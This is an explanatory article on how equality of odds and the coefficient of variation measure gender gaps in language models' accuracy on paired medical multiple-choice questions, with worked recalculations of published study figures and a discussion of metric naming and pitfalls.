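# Equality of odds and the coefficient of variation as measures of whether a language model answers multiple-choice questions equally well across gender variants

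## Asking the same question about a man, a woman and a patient of unstated gender

Equality of odds and the coefficient of variation are two measures of how evenly a language model performs across groups of people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text in reply to text. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark the answers. The model receives a question with lettered options and outputs a letter. Its accuracy is the share of questions for which that letter matches the answer key. With four options, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

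A single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups of patients. A model that answers 58% of a set of medical cases correctly might do better on cases about men than on cases about women. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2025), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in hard clinical cases and summarised them with equality of odds and the coefficient of variation. They had reason to suspect a difference between the sexes because earlier work by Zack and colleagues, which they cite, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was 8% less likely to rate stress testing as highly important for female patients than for male ones. The study's figures come from its preprint, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), which has the same title and abstract as the version in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

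### Why the questions come in pairs

Sorting existing questions by the patient's gender and comparing accuracy can show a gap even when gender has no effect on the model's answers, because the two groups contain different questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of hard cases and 70% of easy ones, whatever the patient's gender. If 60% of the men's cases are hard but only 40% of the women's are, the model scores 58% on the men's cases and 62% on the women's. The difference in case mix accounts for the entire gap of 4 percentage points.

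A paired design avoids this by giving every group the same underlying questions. The researcher takes a case, changes only the patient's gender, and scores the model on each version, or gender variant. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage, has unusually explicit rules for the edit. It swaps pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", and nouns such as "wife" and "husband", and keeps all other medical content as written. In its worked example, a 66-year-old man becomes short of breath in the night, one day after a hip replacement. The edit changes only two words to make the patient a woman.

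Pairing the two versions of each question removes the effect of difficulty on the comparison. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the gap between female and male accuracy is the average, over all questions, of the female score minus the male score. A question the model gets wrong in both versions contributes 0 − 0, and one it gets right in both contributes 1 − 1. The gap therefore comes only from questions the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other, so it no longer matters whether men have the harder illnesses in the original collection.

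### The clinical cases

Benkirane and colleagues took their cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a collection of diagnostic puzzles from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals. Each case has a patient description of about 250 words, a question, four options with one marked as the answer, and a discussion of why that answer is preferable. The researchers first extracted 1,522 cases by following an earlier group's instructions. In August 2024 they extracted a larger set of 1,734, going back to July 2013. The patients in the larger set are 877 men, 830 women, and 27 people of unstated gender.

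The researchers did most of the preparation with a set of rules, which they refined by checking its output on a sample. The rules used text patterns to find each patient's age, gender and ethnicity, and flagged cases about pregnancy and women's health, which the researchers then removed. The rules also reduced the questions to three standard wordings (what is the diagnosis, what to do next, how to interpret the results) and shuffled the options, since a model can favour a letter regardless of the answer beside it. The researchers then made a male, a female and a neutral variant of each remaining case. The neutral variant does not state the patient's gender.

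They ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one. In principle, the same question then always gets the same answer, so a changed answer must come from the changed text, but this is only roughly true in practice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender audit of emergency-room triage, cites evidence that runs at temperature 0 are not fully reproducible. It therefore puts 500 of its cases through one model twice, unchanged, to measure how often the answer changes anyway. Benkirane and colleagues report no such control.

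The test that varied only gender was much smaller than the full collection, with 200 cases from the older extraction, all in oncology, psychiatry or surgery. Each case appeared in its original version and two new ones, for a total of 600 questions. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, answered them. Their instructions were to act as a healthcare professional, ignore any mention of figures, name one letter and then explain the choice in five sentences.

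GPT-4o's result on these 200 cases is the running example. The version tested dates from May 2024 and newer models have long overtaken it, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. The preprint gives an overall accuracy of 58.20%, with female variants 0.50 points below neutral and male variants 2.00 points below. The average of the three accuracies must therefore be 2.5/3, or about 0.83 points, below the neutral figure, which puts neutral near 59.03%. With 200 questions, an accuracy can only be a multiple of half a point, so neutral is 59.0%, female 58.5% and male 57.0%.

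| Gender variant | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 118 | 59.0% |
| Female | 117 | 58.5% |
| Male | 114 | 57.0% |

These average 58.17%, which rounds to the published overall figure. Accuracy is lowest for male patients, by four questions out of 200. A gap that small may be sampling error, and even if it is real, attributing it to the model requires one more assumption.

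### The right answer has to stay right

The comparison assumes that the option marked correct for the original patient remains correct for the altered one. If it does not, the answer key is wrong for one of the variants, and a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

Some cases clearly don't work when the patient's gender is changed. The preprint includes a sample case about a 54-year-old woman who had false-positive syphilis tests during two pregnancies, and one of the four options attributes her current test result to those pregnancies. No male version of that case makes sense. The exclusion rules are meant to remove such cases, and a search for pregnancy-related words should find them. The preprint gives no matching example for men, though prostate and testicular disease would be expected in oncology and surgery, two of the three specialities in the gender-only test. The rules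 may have removed those cases too.

A condition that both sexes get, but not equally often, is harder to deal with. In another invented example, diseases X and Y look much alike. Out of every 1,000 men, 4 have X and 4 have Y. Out of every 1,000 women, 1 has X and 4 have Y. The findings in the case are twice as likely in a patient with X as in a patient with Y. The weight of each diagnosis is how common the disease is multiplied by how likely it is to produce the findings.

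| Patient | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 | X, with probability 67% |
| Woman | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Y, with probability 67% |
| Unstated (men and women equally likely) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 8 × 1 = 8 | X, with probability 56% |

Suppose the journal's patient was a man, so the answer key gives X for all three versions, although the correct answer for a woman is Y. A model that reasons perfectly answers X for the man, X for the patient of unstated gender, and Y for the woman, but loses a mark for the last answer. A model that ignores gender answers X three times, gets full marks, and looks perfectly fair, even though it is wrong about the woman.

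If the journal's patient had been a woman, the answer key would have listed Y, and the same good model would have lost its points on the other two variants. In a collection with about as many men as women, some of these losses cancel out in the averages, but not necessarily all. Among 200 questions, four more such cases in one direction than in the other are enough to create a gap of 2 percentage points, as large as the one in the running example.

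Finding these cases takes medical knowledge, because the text contains no keywords that identify them. Benkirane and colleagues list the absence of healthcare professionals among the limitations of their work. They also note that sex and hormones affect many biomarkers, which makes results in this field hard to interpret. In their gender-only test, a follow-up question asked the model to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant the patient's gender was to the case. They could easily have tested the assumption by dropping the cases with high ratings and recalculating the accuracies.

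### DiversityMedQA's filter

*DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, McBride and colleagues, 2024) built its dataset by applying a similar filter to MedQA, a large set of questions from medical board exams. It used GPT-4 to reason through whether changing the patient's gender would change the clinical outcome. Of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set, GPT-4 passed 671 and rejected 602. Cleaning by hand reduced the 671 to 540, and adding 501 questions from MedQA's training set brought the total to 1,041.

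GPT-4 flagged 602 questions, or 47%, as ones where gender may affect the answer. Either gender matters in nearly half of all board exam questions or GPT-4 was overcautious, and we can't tell which from the count alone. But even if the true share is only a fraction of that, removing pregnancy and women's health from the JAMA cases leaves many in which gender may still affect the answer.

It is also unclear how far to trust a model to judge whether gender is relevant to a question. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) told models to play a man or a woman, then asked them whether the patient's gender was relevant to a diagnosis. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B called gender relevant more often in the male role, on both easy and medium questions. GPT-4.1 showed a significant difference only on the easy ones. A judgement that changes with the model's assigned gender is not a solid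 basis for a gender test, although the result from GPT-4.1, the stronger model, is fairly reassuring. Rawat and colleagues, who had no medical professionals on their team either, concede that they may have missed some sex-specific questions.

They then swapped every gendered detail and gave both versions to five models. One of their examples concerns a 50-year-old with heart failure who receives an experimental drug modelled on a hormone that makes the kidneys shed salt and water. In the woman's version the model correctly describes what the drug does. In the man's version it begins correctly and then concludes that he will absorb more sodium and water, the opposite of what it has just explained. Nothing about the drug depends on the patient's sex. Over the full set the accuracies came out like this, counting the first answer each model gave:

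| Model | Original wording | All patients female | All patients male |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.0% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.3% | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.4% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.5% | 36.7% | 35.0% |

The difference between female and male was not statistically significant for any model, and Rawat and colleagues conclude that the models were not medically biased by gender. That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. It is also hard to reconcile with their observation, from reading the answers, that words of distress such as "crying" or "clutching abdomen" led to different answers for men and women, most of all in GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B. Still, with most of the doubtful questions removed, the accuracy gaps are small.

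### What else changes with the gender

The table also shows that GPT-4o and Gemini do worse on both the all-female and the all-male set than on the original wording. Each set should contain the original text wherever the patient already had the right gender, so the loss presumably comes from the edited questions, whichever way the gender was changed. It may be partly noise, since GPT-4o's loss shrinks to 0.3 points when Rawat and colleagues take the majority of five answers instead of the first one. But the models may be reacting to the editing as well as to the gender.

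Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. They explain that changing the gender also changes the wording, and a model may respond to the wording. Comparing versions of the same case therefore removes differences in difficulty between cases, but it isolates gender less cleanly than it seems to. They propose comparing every gender edit with a neutral rewording that changes about as much text, and counting only the excess over the rewording's effect as a gender effect.

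In the JAMA data this matters most for the neutral variant. Only about 1% of the patients in the older extraction had no stated gender, so nearly every neutral question is edited, whereas the male and female variants each include a large share of originals. The neutral variant also removes the patient's gender, while the others swap it, and a model may still assume one. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which also generates male, female and neutral variants from one template, first has four models guess the patient's sex from the neutral text. Accuracy on the neutral variant therefore isn't necessarily the model's accuracy when gender plays no part.

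### From three accuracies to one number

Three accuracies are easy to compare for a single model. But Benkirane and colleagues tested eight models with three prompts each, on cases that also varied ethnicity, and the gender results alone come to 72 accuracies. That is too many to rank the models by eye or to see whether a prompt has made one of them fairer. Averaging the differences from neutral does not help, because a model that scored 2 points higher for women and 2 points lower for men would average zero.

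The study reports two numbers for each model, both of which are zero when all the accuracies are equal and grow as the accuracies move apart. The one it labels "Equality of Odds" is in practice the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. For GPT-4o in the running example, this is 2.00, the gap between the neutral accuracy (highest) and the male accuracy (lowest). The other, the coefficient of variation, measures the typical spread of the three accuracies relative to their average, and is 1.76 in the same example.

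## Equality of odds, and how it becomes a gap in accuracy

The name "Equality of Odds" comes from a fairness condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for programs that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They called it equalized odds, where "odds" means chances, and later writers use both names. A program satisfies the condition if, among people with the same true outcome, its predictions do not depend on group. For example, it must predict repayment equally often for men and women among borrowers who will repay, and also among borrowers who will default.

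In symbols, A is the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction. Equalized odds holds if, for any two groups a and b and any outcomes j and k,

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = b)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of odds as an alternative to demographic parity, the rule that a program should give the favourable prediction to the same share of every group. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy men and an equal share of women who are not creditworthy. If the groups repay at different rates, a program that predicts every loan correctly violates demographic parity but satisfies equality of odds. A bank that refuses everybody also satisfies equality of odds, so meeting the condition shows that a program performs evenly across groups, not that it performs well.

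Checking equality of odds takes three facts about each person: their group, the true outcome and the prediction. Nobody has to look inside the program, so outsiders can check commercial language models using only the models' answers. But Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical figures even though most people would judge their fairness differently, and no test that uses only these three facts can tell them apart.

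### Two possible answers

When there are two possible outcomes, one called positive and the other negative, equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the program labels positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive.

An invented test has 100 cases and two possible answers, "treat" and "wait", each correct in 50 cases. A model answers two versions of each case, one about a woman and one about a man.

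| Patient | "Treat" is correct (50 cases) | "Wait" is correct (50 cases) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40 right, 10 wrong | 20 right, 30 wrong | 60% |
| Man | 20 right, 30 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong | 60% |

Accuracy is 60% for both women and men. But if "treat" is the positive answer, the true positive rate is 80% for women and 40% for men, and the false positive rate is 60% for women and 20% for men, so equalized odds fails by 40 percentage points on both rates. The model chooses treatment for many women who could have waited and fails to choose it for many men who needed it, which a comparison of accuracies would not reveal.

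Equalized odds is either satisfied or not, so saying that it fails "by 40 points" requires choosing how to measure the gap. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) compares each rate between every pair of groups and reports the largest difference. Zero means the rates are equal across groups, and a higher number is worse.

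*Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) uses a measure with a more direct meaning, the smallest share of people whom the model must be treating differently from a common baseline. In the treat/wait example, the best baseline recommends treatment to 80% of patients who need it and waiting to 80% of those who can wait. The men's 20 correct "treat" answers fit that baseline if 25 of the 50 men who need treatment get the baseline treatment and the model tells the other 25 to wait. The same arithmetic applies to the women who can wait. That makes 50 people out of 200, so the unfairness is 25%. This figure and the 40 points are both correct for the same set of answers.

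Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people whose true outcome is the advantageous one. For loans, it requires that borrowers who would repay all have the same chance of approval, but it places no requirement on borrowers who would default. In a clinical test, someone first has to decide which answer is advantageous. If it is treatment, a model that treats 80% of both the women and the men who need it satisfies equal opportunity, even if it treats 60% of the women and 20% of the men who could have waited.

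### More than two answers

A model that sorts patients into "routine", "urgent" and "emergency" has three possible answers, so there are nine rates to compare. A confusion matrix shows them in a table, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer the model can give. The row for emergencies might show that the model labels 70% of them emergency, 20% urgent and 10% routine. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same confusion matrix. The formula of Hardt and colleagues covers this case because it doesn't limit the number of outcomes.

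A more lenient version, which Grazioso and colleagues call diagonal equality, compares only the diagonal. For each correct answer, the model must be right equally often in every group, but its mistakes may differ. With two possible answers this is the same as equalized odds, because there is only one way to be wrong. With three, a model can satisfy diagonal equality and still fail equalized odds. Suppose a model recognises 70% of emergencies in both sexes, but labels the remaining women urgent and the remaining men routine. The diagonal is equal on emergencies, but equalized odds fails by 30 points, and the misjudged men wait much longer than the misjudged women.

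Whether that should count as unfair depends on the decision. Sabato and colleagues argue for comparing the whole matrix, because it matters to a patient which wrong diagnosis they receive. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, see a use for both versions. If a program predicts when an offender will commit another crime, they want equal rates for each kind of error, since predicting three years is much worse when the truth is one year than when it is two. But if a college has already accepted a group of students and is assigning each to an honours programme, a scholarship or regular admission, every outcome is good, and they think comparing the diagonal may be enough. Diagnosis looks much more like the first case.

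Equal accuracy is a still looser standard. It compares only the total number of correct answers for each group, whatever the correct answers were. Grazioso and colleagues show how much this can miss with an example of four loan applicants, two men and two women, of whom one man and one woman can repay. A lender that approves both men and refuses both women has an accuracy of 50% for each sex.

They also tested this on real data by training a random forest, a standard prediction method, to sort people in Adult, a widely used dataset, into three classes by income and education. Its accuracy differed by 3.7 points between men and women, but the largest gap between the confusion matrices for the two groups was 33.4 points, about nine times as much.

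### Several names for the same condition

Equality of odds has more than one definition for questions with more than two answers. Putzel and Lee define a "term-by-term" version, which compares the whole matrix, and a "classwise" version, which compares the diagonal together with one overall false detection rate for each class. They call a comparison of the diagonal alone "multiclass equality of opportunity". *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses "equal opportunity" for this comparison, although the original condition of that name covers only one advantageous outcome.

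Grazioso and colleagues complain about this and propose fixed names. They found versions of the weaker conditions labelled "overall accuracy" and "max loss discrepancy", among other names. They also found a 2024 paper by Purificato and colleagues that presents the diagonal condition as the multi-class form of equalized odds. Even "overall accuracy equality" is ambiguous. It means equal accuracy in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), but in Purificato's paper it compares sums of precisions. The precision for an answer is how often the model is right when it gives that answer.

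| Name in Grazioso and colleagues' scheme | What must be equal across groups | Other names for it |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Every cell of the confusion matrix | "Term-by-term equality of odds" (Putzel and Lee), "equal odds" (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Diagonal equality | The share answered correctly, for each correct answer separately | "Multiclass equality of opportunity" (Putzel and Lee), "equal opportunity" (Zhang and colleagues) |
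| Equal accuracy | The share answered correctly overall | "Overall accuracy equality" (Alghamdi and colleagues) |

None of these papers uses "equality of odds" to mean equal accuracy, and Alghamdi and colleagues list the two as separate criteria. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name alone what a reported "Equality of Odds" of 2.00 measures. Benkirane and colleagues describe theirs as a check that performance is consistent across groups "for both positive and negative outcomes", but give no formula. That description fits the two-outcome version, which uses true and false positive rates. However, their questions have four options, so it is not obvious what would count as a positive outcome.

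### The same answer key for everyone

A paired test is in one respect easier to judge than a loan or a court decision. Fairness criteria often conflict, and the best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be classified as higher risk as white defendants who did not. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true because the groups reoffended at different rates.

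The treat/wait test shows how this happens. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases that need treatment and 60% of cases that can wait, in each of two groups. The groups' confusion matrices, expressed as rates, are identical, so equalized odds holds. Suppose also that 80% of one group needs treatment and only 20% of the other does.

| Share of group needing treatment | Accuracy | Share of "treat" answers that are right |
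|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% | 66% | 36% |

The model satisfies equalized odds but fails both of the other measures. It could satisfy them only by violating equalized odds or by making no errors.

This cannot happen when every group gets the same cases with the same answer key. The mix of correct answers is then identical, so two groups with equal confusion matrices must also have equal accuracy, equal shares of "treat" answers and equally reliable "treat" answers. The proofs of conflict that Grazioso and colleagues set out all start from the assumption that the true answer is related to the group, and a paired test removes that relation. They also describe equalized odds as strictly stronger than equal accuracy, which is correct for a paired test but wrong for the two groups in the table. Even in a paired test, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equalized odds, as the 60% accuracies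 in the treat/wait example show.

All of this assumes, as before, that the answer key is right for every gender variant.

### Option letters carry no meaning

"Treat" means the same thing in every case, but "B" might stand for a skin cancer in one question and a repeat blood test in the next. Benkirane and colleagues also shuffled the options. A confusion matrix of letters would record how often the model chose C when the answer was A, which has no medical interpretation. It could show that the model favours particular letters, and if the model favoured A only when the patient was a woman, the matrices for the two sexes would differ. That would be strange and worth reporting, but it would not show whether the model undertreats anyone.

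If the answer options are shuffled and the model is not biased towards any letter, its probability of being right equals its accuracy whichever letter is correct, and its errors spread evenly over the other three letters. With an accuracy of 58%, each row of the matrix would have 58% on the diagonal and 14% in each remaining cell. Because accuracy determines the whole matrix, two groups have the same matrix exactly when they have the same accuracy.

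Real results would only approximate this. In a test of 200 questions, each letter is correct about 50 times, so one changed answer moves a cell by 2 points. That is as large as the gap between neutral and male accuracy for GPT-4o in the running example. Searching all 16 cells for the largest difference would mostly turn up noise.

Labelling the options by their content would produce a meaningful matrix from such questions. For questions that ask what to do next, a clinician could mark each option as active treatment, further testing or observation, and the analysis could then check whether the model's errors lean towards observation for one sex. This takes much more work than comparing letters with an answer key, but without it equalized odds can compare very little besides whether answers are right or wrong.

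### From true and false positives to accuracy

True and false positive rates can still be calculated for multiple-choice questions by treating each option as a separate yes/no decision, and this method leads directly to the accuracy range. The true answer for an option is "yes" if the option is correct, and the model's prediction is "yes" if the model chose it. A four-option question becomes four decisions, one with a true "yes" and three with a true "no".

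We now pool all the decisions for one group. If there are N questions with k options each and the model's accuracy is a, it answers aN questions correctly.

- There are N true "yes" decisions, one per question. The model says "yes" to aN of them, so the true positive rate is aN/N = a.
- There are (k − 1)N true "no" decisions. Each wrong answer puts exactly one "yes" on an option that should have had a "no", and there are (1 − a)N wrong answers. The false positive rate is therefore (1 − a)/(k − 1).

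Both rates depend only on accuracy. If the highest accuracy among the groups exceeds the lowest by R, the true positive rates differ by up to R and the false positive rates by up to R/(k − 1). With two or more options R/(k − 1) is never larger than R. So the rule of reporting the largest gap gives R, the accuracy range. For GPT-4o in the running example, with k = 4:

| Gender variant | True positive rate | False positive rate |
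|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59.0% | 41.0/3 = 13.67% |
| Female | 58.5% | 41.5/3 = 13.83% |
| Male | 57.0% | 43.0/3 = 14.33% |
| Largest gap | 2.00 points | 0.67 points |

This keeps the terms of equalized odds but loses most of their meaning, because "positive" now refers to whichever option is correct instead of a particular outcome, such as treatment or a loan. In the treat/wait example, the same calculation gives both sexes a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. The largest gap is therefore zero, although the original condition failed by 40 points. The gap disappears because the calculation pools cases that need treatment with cases that can wait.

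Converting questions with several answers into yes/no decisions can distort the result even without pooling. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on the same predictions from the Adult dataset. They merged two of the three classes, leaving only the question of whether a person had both low income and low education. The equalized-odds gap between men and women fell from 33.4 points to 9.1. Across their experiments, such conversions usually made a program look fairer than it was, although a few made it look worse.

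### Refusals

The derivation holds only if the model picks an option for every question. Language models sometimes decline to answer, or write a paragraph without naming a letter. Such a response is scored as wrong but doesn't count as a "yes" for any option. If r is the share of questions without a usable answer, the true positive rate is still a, but the false positive rate becomes (1 − a − r)/(k − 1).

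Suppose a model answers half of the four-option questions correctly for both women and men. For women, it picks a wrong option in the other half. For men, it picks a wrong option in 20% of questions and refuses to answer the remaining 30%. The accuracy range is zero, but the false positive rate is 50/3 = 16.7% for women and 20/3 = 6.7% for men, a gap of 10 points. With four options, the false positive gap can exceed the accuracy range only if refusal rates differ between groups by more than twice as much as accuracies do, so a few refusals make no difference to the reported number. But a model that refuses more often for one sex could easily pass that threshold.

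Benkirane and colleagues instructed their models to answer only with the letters A to D, which should keep refusals rare. Reporting refusals for each gender alongside accuracy would be sensible for models with strict safety training, or for questions about drugs or self-harm.

### Checking the published figures

The preprint gives no formula, so the way to confirm that its "Equality of Odds" is the accuracy range is to recompute its figures. For the test that varied only gender, the subtraction used for GPT-4o also reproduces the figures for the other two models, with neutral counted as zero.

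| Model | Female minus neutral | Male minus neutral | Accuracy range | Published "Equality of Odds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.50 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three match exactly, as do the three gender figures from the test that also varied ethnicity (3.77, 1.26 and 1.59). In the comparison of prompts, which covers eight models with three prompts each, the published value equals the accuracy range to the second decimal in all 24 rows. Other readings of the name don't fit. For instance, averaging the gaps in the true and false positive rates would give 1.33 for GPT-4o, not 2.00. The fine-tuning experiment is the exception, because its reported gender values fit the gap between male and female alone.

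Benkirane and colleagues may have used fairness software that calculated both rates and returned the larger gap, or they may have subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. Both methods give the same result. In Grazioso and colleagues' terms, the study measured departures from equal accuracy and published them under the name of a stricter condition. The numbers are fine as measures of differences in accuracy, but a low value does not show that the models satisfy equalized odds in the original sense.

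### Reading an accuracy range

The name "Equality of Odds" also makes the number easy to misread. A higher value means a larger gap, so 2.00 is less equal than 0.50. A reader who assumed that higher values meant more equality would pick GPT-4o as the fairest of the three models, when its accuracy is the least even.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest groups. When Benkirane and colleagues combined three gender variants with three ethnicities, they had nine groups of 72 questions each. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was between 69.44% and 72.22% in eight of them and 75.00% in the ninth, Asian patients of unstated gender. The range over all nine is 5.56 points, but without that group it would be half that, 2.78 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also have a range of 5.56 points, which is four questions out of 72. With groups this small, only a few values are possible, so it is not surprising that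 the three models have the same range.

The range also tends to grow with the number of groups. Adding a group can widen the range but never narrow it. The same is true of splitting a group in two, because the accuracy of the whole group lies between the accuracies of its parts. In the same experiment, GPT-4o has a range of 1.26 points over the three gender variants and 5.56 points over the nine combinations. Ranges over three groups and over nine are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and cases.

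Sabato and colleagues also object that plain differences between rates are close to zero whenever the event is rare. This hardly matters for models that answer about half the questions correctly, but it does matter for a very accurate one. If a model's accuracy is 99% for men and 98% for women, the range is only one percentage point, but women get wrong answers twice as often. Alghamdi and colleagues instead use the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate, but Sabato and colleagues point out that ratios become enormous when a rate is close to zero.

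### GenderBench's plain difference

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) makes the same comparison but calls it a difference in success rates. One of the suite's 14 tests for gender bias uses 930 medical questions from the dataset of Rawat and colleagues, each asked about both a male and a female patient. The suite reports the share answered correctly for each gender and the difference between them. Pikuliak files this difference under "outcome disparity", which also covers unequal decisions about loans or jobs.

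The difference is male accuracy minus female accuracy, so a positive value means the model is more accurate for men. It would be +1 for a model that answered every question correctly for men and none for women, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for a model with no gap. A model that guesses at random also has an expected value of 0. The suite also calculates the absolute value, which is identical to the accuracy range when there are only two groups. Pikuliak lists the absolute difference as the main result in the overview table, but names the signed one in the description of the test.

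Some of the suite's other practices suit multiple-choice questions better than a bare range does. The suite counts unusable answers, such as refusals, separately from errors. It can ask each question with the options in several different orders, up to all 120 orders of five options, which evens out any preference for a letter. It also reports a 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling the results many times. Pikuliak warns that this resampling does not suit every measure and gives the maximum as an example. This is a problem for an accuracy range over three or more groups, because that range is a maximum minus a minimum. Another weakness is that several of the questions concern pregnancy, according to the documentation.

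The signed difference shows a reversal in the clinical study that can't be seen in the published ranges, which are all positive. In the test that varied only gender, male minus female accuracy is −1.00 points for GPT-3.5, −1.50 for GPT-4o and −0.50 for GPT-4 Turbo, so all three models did slightly better on female patients. In the test that also varied ethnicity, the differences are +3.17, 0.00 and +0.40, so no model did better on female patients and GPT-3.5 did clearly worse. The two tests used different cases, so the reversal may be due to case selection or chance, but it is hard to describe any of these models as favouring one sex.

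GPT-4o's result in the ethnicity test also shows how much including the neutral variant can affect the measure. Its accuracy was the same for women and men, 1.26 points below neutral. The signed difference is therefore zero, but the published "Equality of Odds" is 1.26. The whole gap comes from the questions that did not state the patient's gender, nearly all of which the researchers had to edit.

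## The coefficient of variation of accuracy

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a set of numbers divided by their mean, and the standard deviation is the typical distance of the numbers from that mean. For G groups with accuracies a₁ to a_G and mean accuracy ā,

s = √( Σ (a_g − ā)² / (G − 1) )

CV = 100% × s / ā

where s is the standard deviation and Σ means adding up over all the groups. For GPT-4o in the running example, the accuracies are 59.0%, 58.5% and 57.0%, and the calculation has five steps:

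1. The mean is 174.5/3 = 58.17%.
2. The distances from the mean are +0.83, +0.33 and −1.17 points.
3. Their squares are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.36, which add up to 2.17 before rounding.
4. Dividing by 3 − 1 = 2 gives 1.08, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.04 points.
5. Dividing by the mean gives 1.04/58.17 = 1.79%.

The published figure is 1.76, which is close but not identical.

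The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the CV in 1896, in a study of heredity, to compare how much men and women vary in body size. Men in his data were about 13/12 as tall as women, and he reasoned that their deviations from the average should be larger in the same ratio. Dividing by the mean adjusts for this, so a deviation of 13 millimetres in a man counts as much as one of 12 millimetres in a woman. Pearson warned that the CV might be only a convenient expression and not a meaningful way to compare populations, though he believed it was more than that. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, which credits Pearson, gives a second reason to divide by the mean, which is that the result has no units, so heights in inches and heights in centimetres have the same CV.

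### Which version the study used

The sample standard deviation, used above, divides the sum of squares by the number of groups minus one, while the population version divides by the number of groups. With three groups, the population version is 18% lower, because √(2/3) is 0.82. With nine groups, it is 6% lower. By default, Python's NumPy library uses the population version and its pandas library uses the sample version.

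Benkirane and colleagues define the CV as the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, without saying which version they mean. Recalculating their gender figures settles it:

| Test | Model | Sample version | Population version | Published CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | GPT-3.5 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Gender only | GPT-4o | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| Gender only | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
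| Gender and ethnicity | GPT-3.5 | 4.04 | 3.30 | 4.06 |
| Gender and ethnicity | GPT-4o | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Gender and ethnicity | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

The preprint reports 36 CVs of accuracy, including those across ethnicities, across the nine combinations of gender and ethnicity, and across prompts. The sample version of the formula matches 35 of them to within about 0.04. The exception is GPT-4o across the nine combinations, where the formula gives 3.34 and the preprint reports 3.24. It isn't clear what causes the small differences. Dividing by the neutral accuracy instead of the mean gives exactly 1.76 in the running example, but fits worse in the test that also varied ethnicity.

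The sample version is a slightly odd choice here. Statisticians divide by one less than the number of values when those values are a sample from a larger population, and male, female and neutral are not a sample from a longer list of variants. The choice doesn't affect comparisons of models over the same number of groups, but it does affect comparisons between papers that used different versions, since the same three accuracies can give a CV of 1.79 with the sample version and 1.46 with the population version.

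A bigger discrepancy is that the tables report the CVs of the accuracies themselves, while the methods section describes the CV as the variability of effect sizes, which measure how strongly a model's answers depend on the patient's group. If the effects were the differences from neutral, for example, GPT-4o's would be −0.5 and −2.0 points, and their CV would be about 85% in absolute value, not the published 1.76%.

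### Every group counts

The CV depends on every group's accuracy, whereas the accuracy range depends only on the highest and the lowest. Suppose one model scores 60%, 58% and 56% on three gender variants and another scores 60%, 60% and 56%. Both have a range of 4 points, but the standard deviation is 2.00 points for the first model and 2.31 for the second, and the CVs are 3.4% and 3.9%. With three groups and a fixed range, the middle group can change the standard deviation by at most about 15%. With nine groups, those between the highest and the lowest have more influence.

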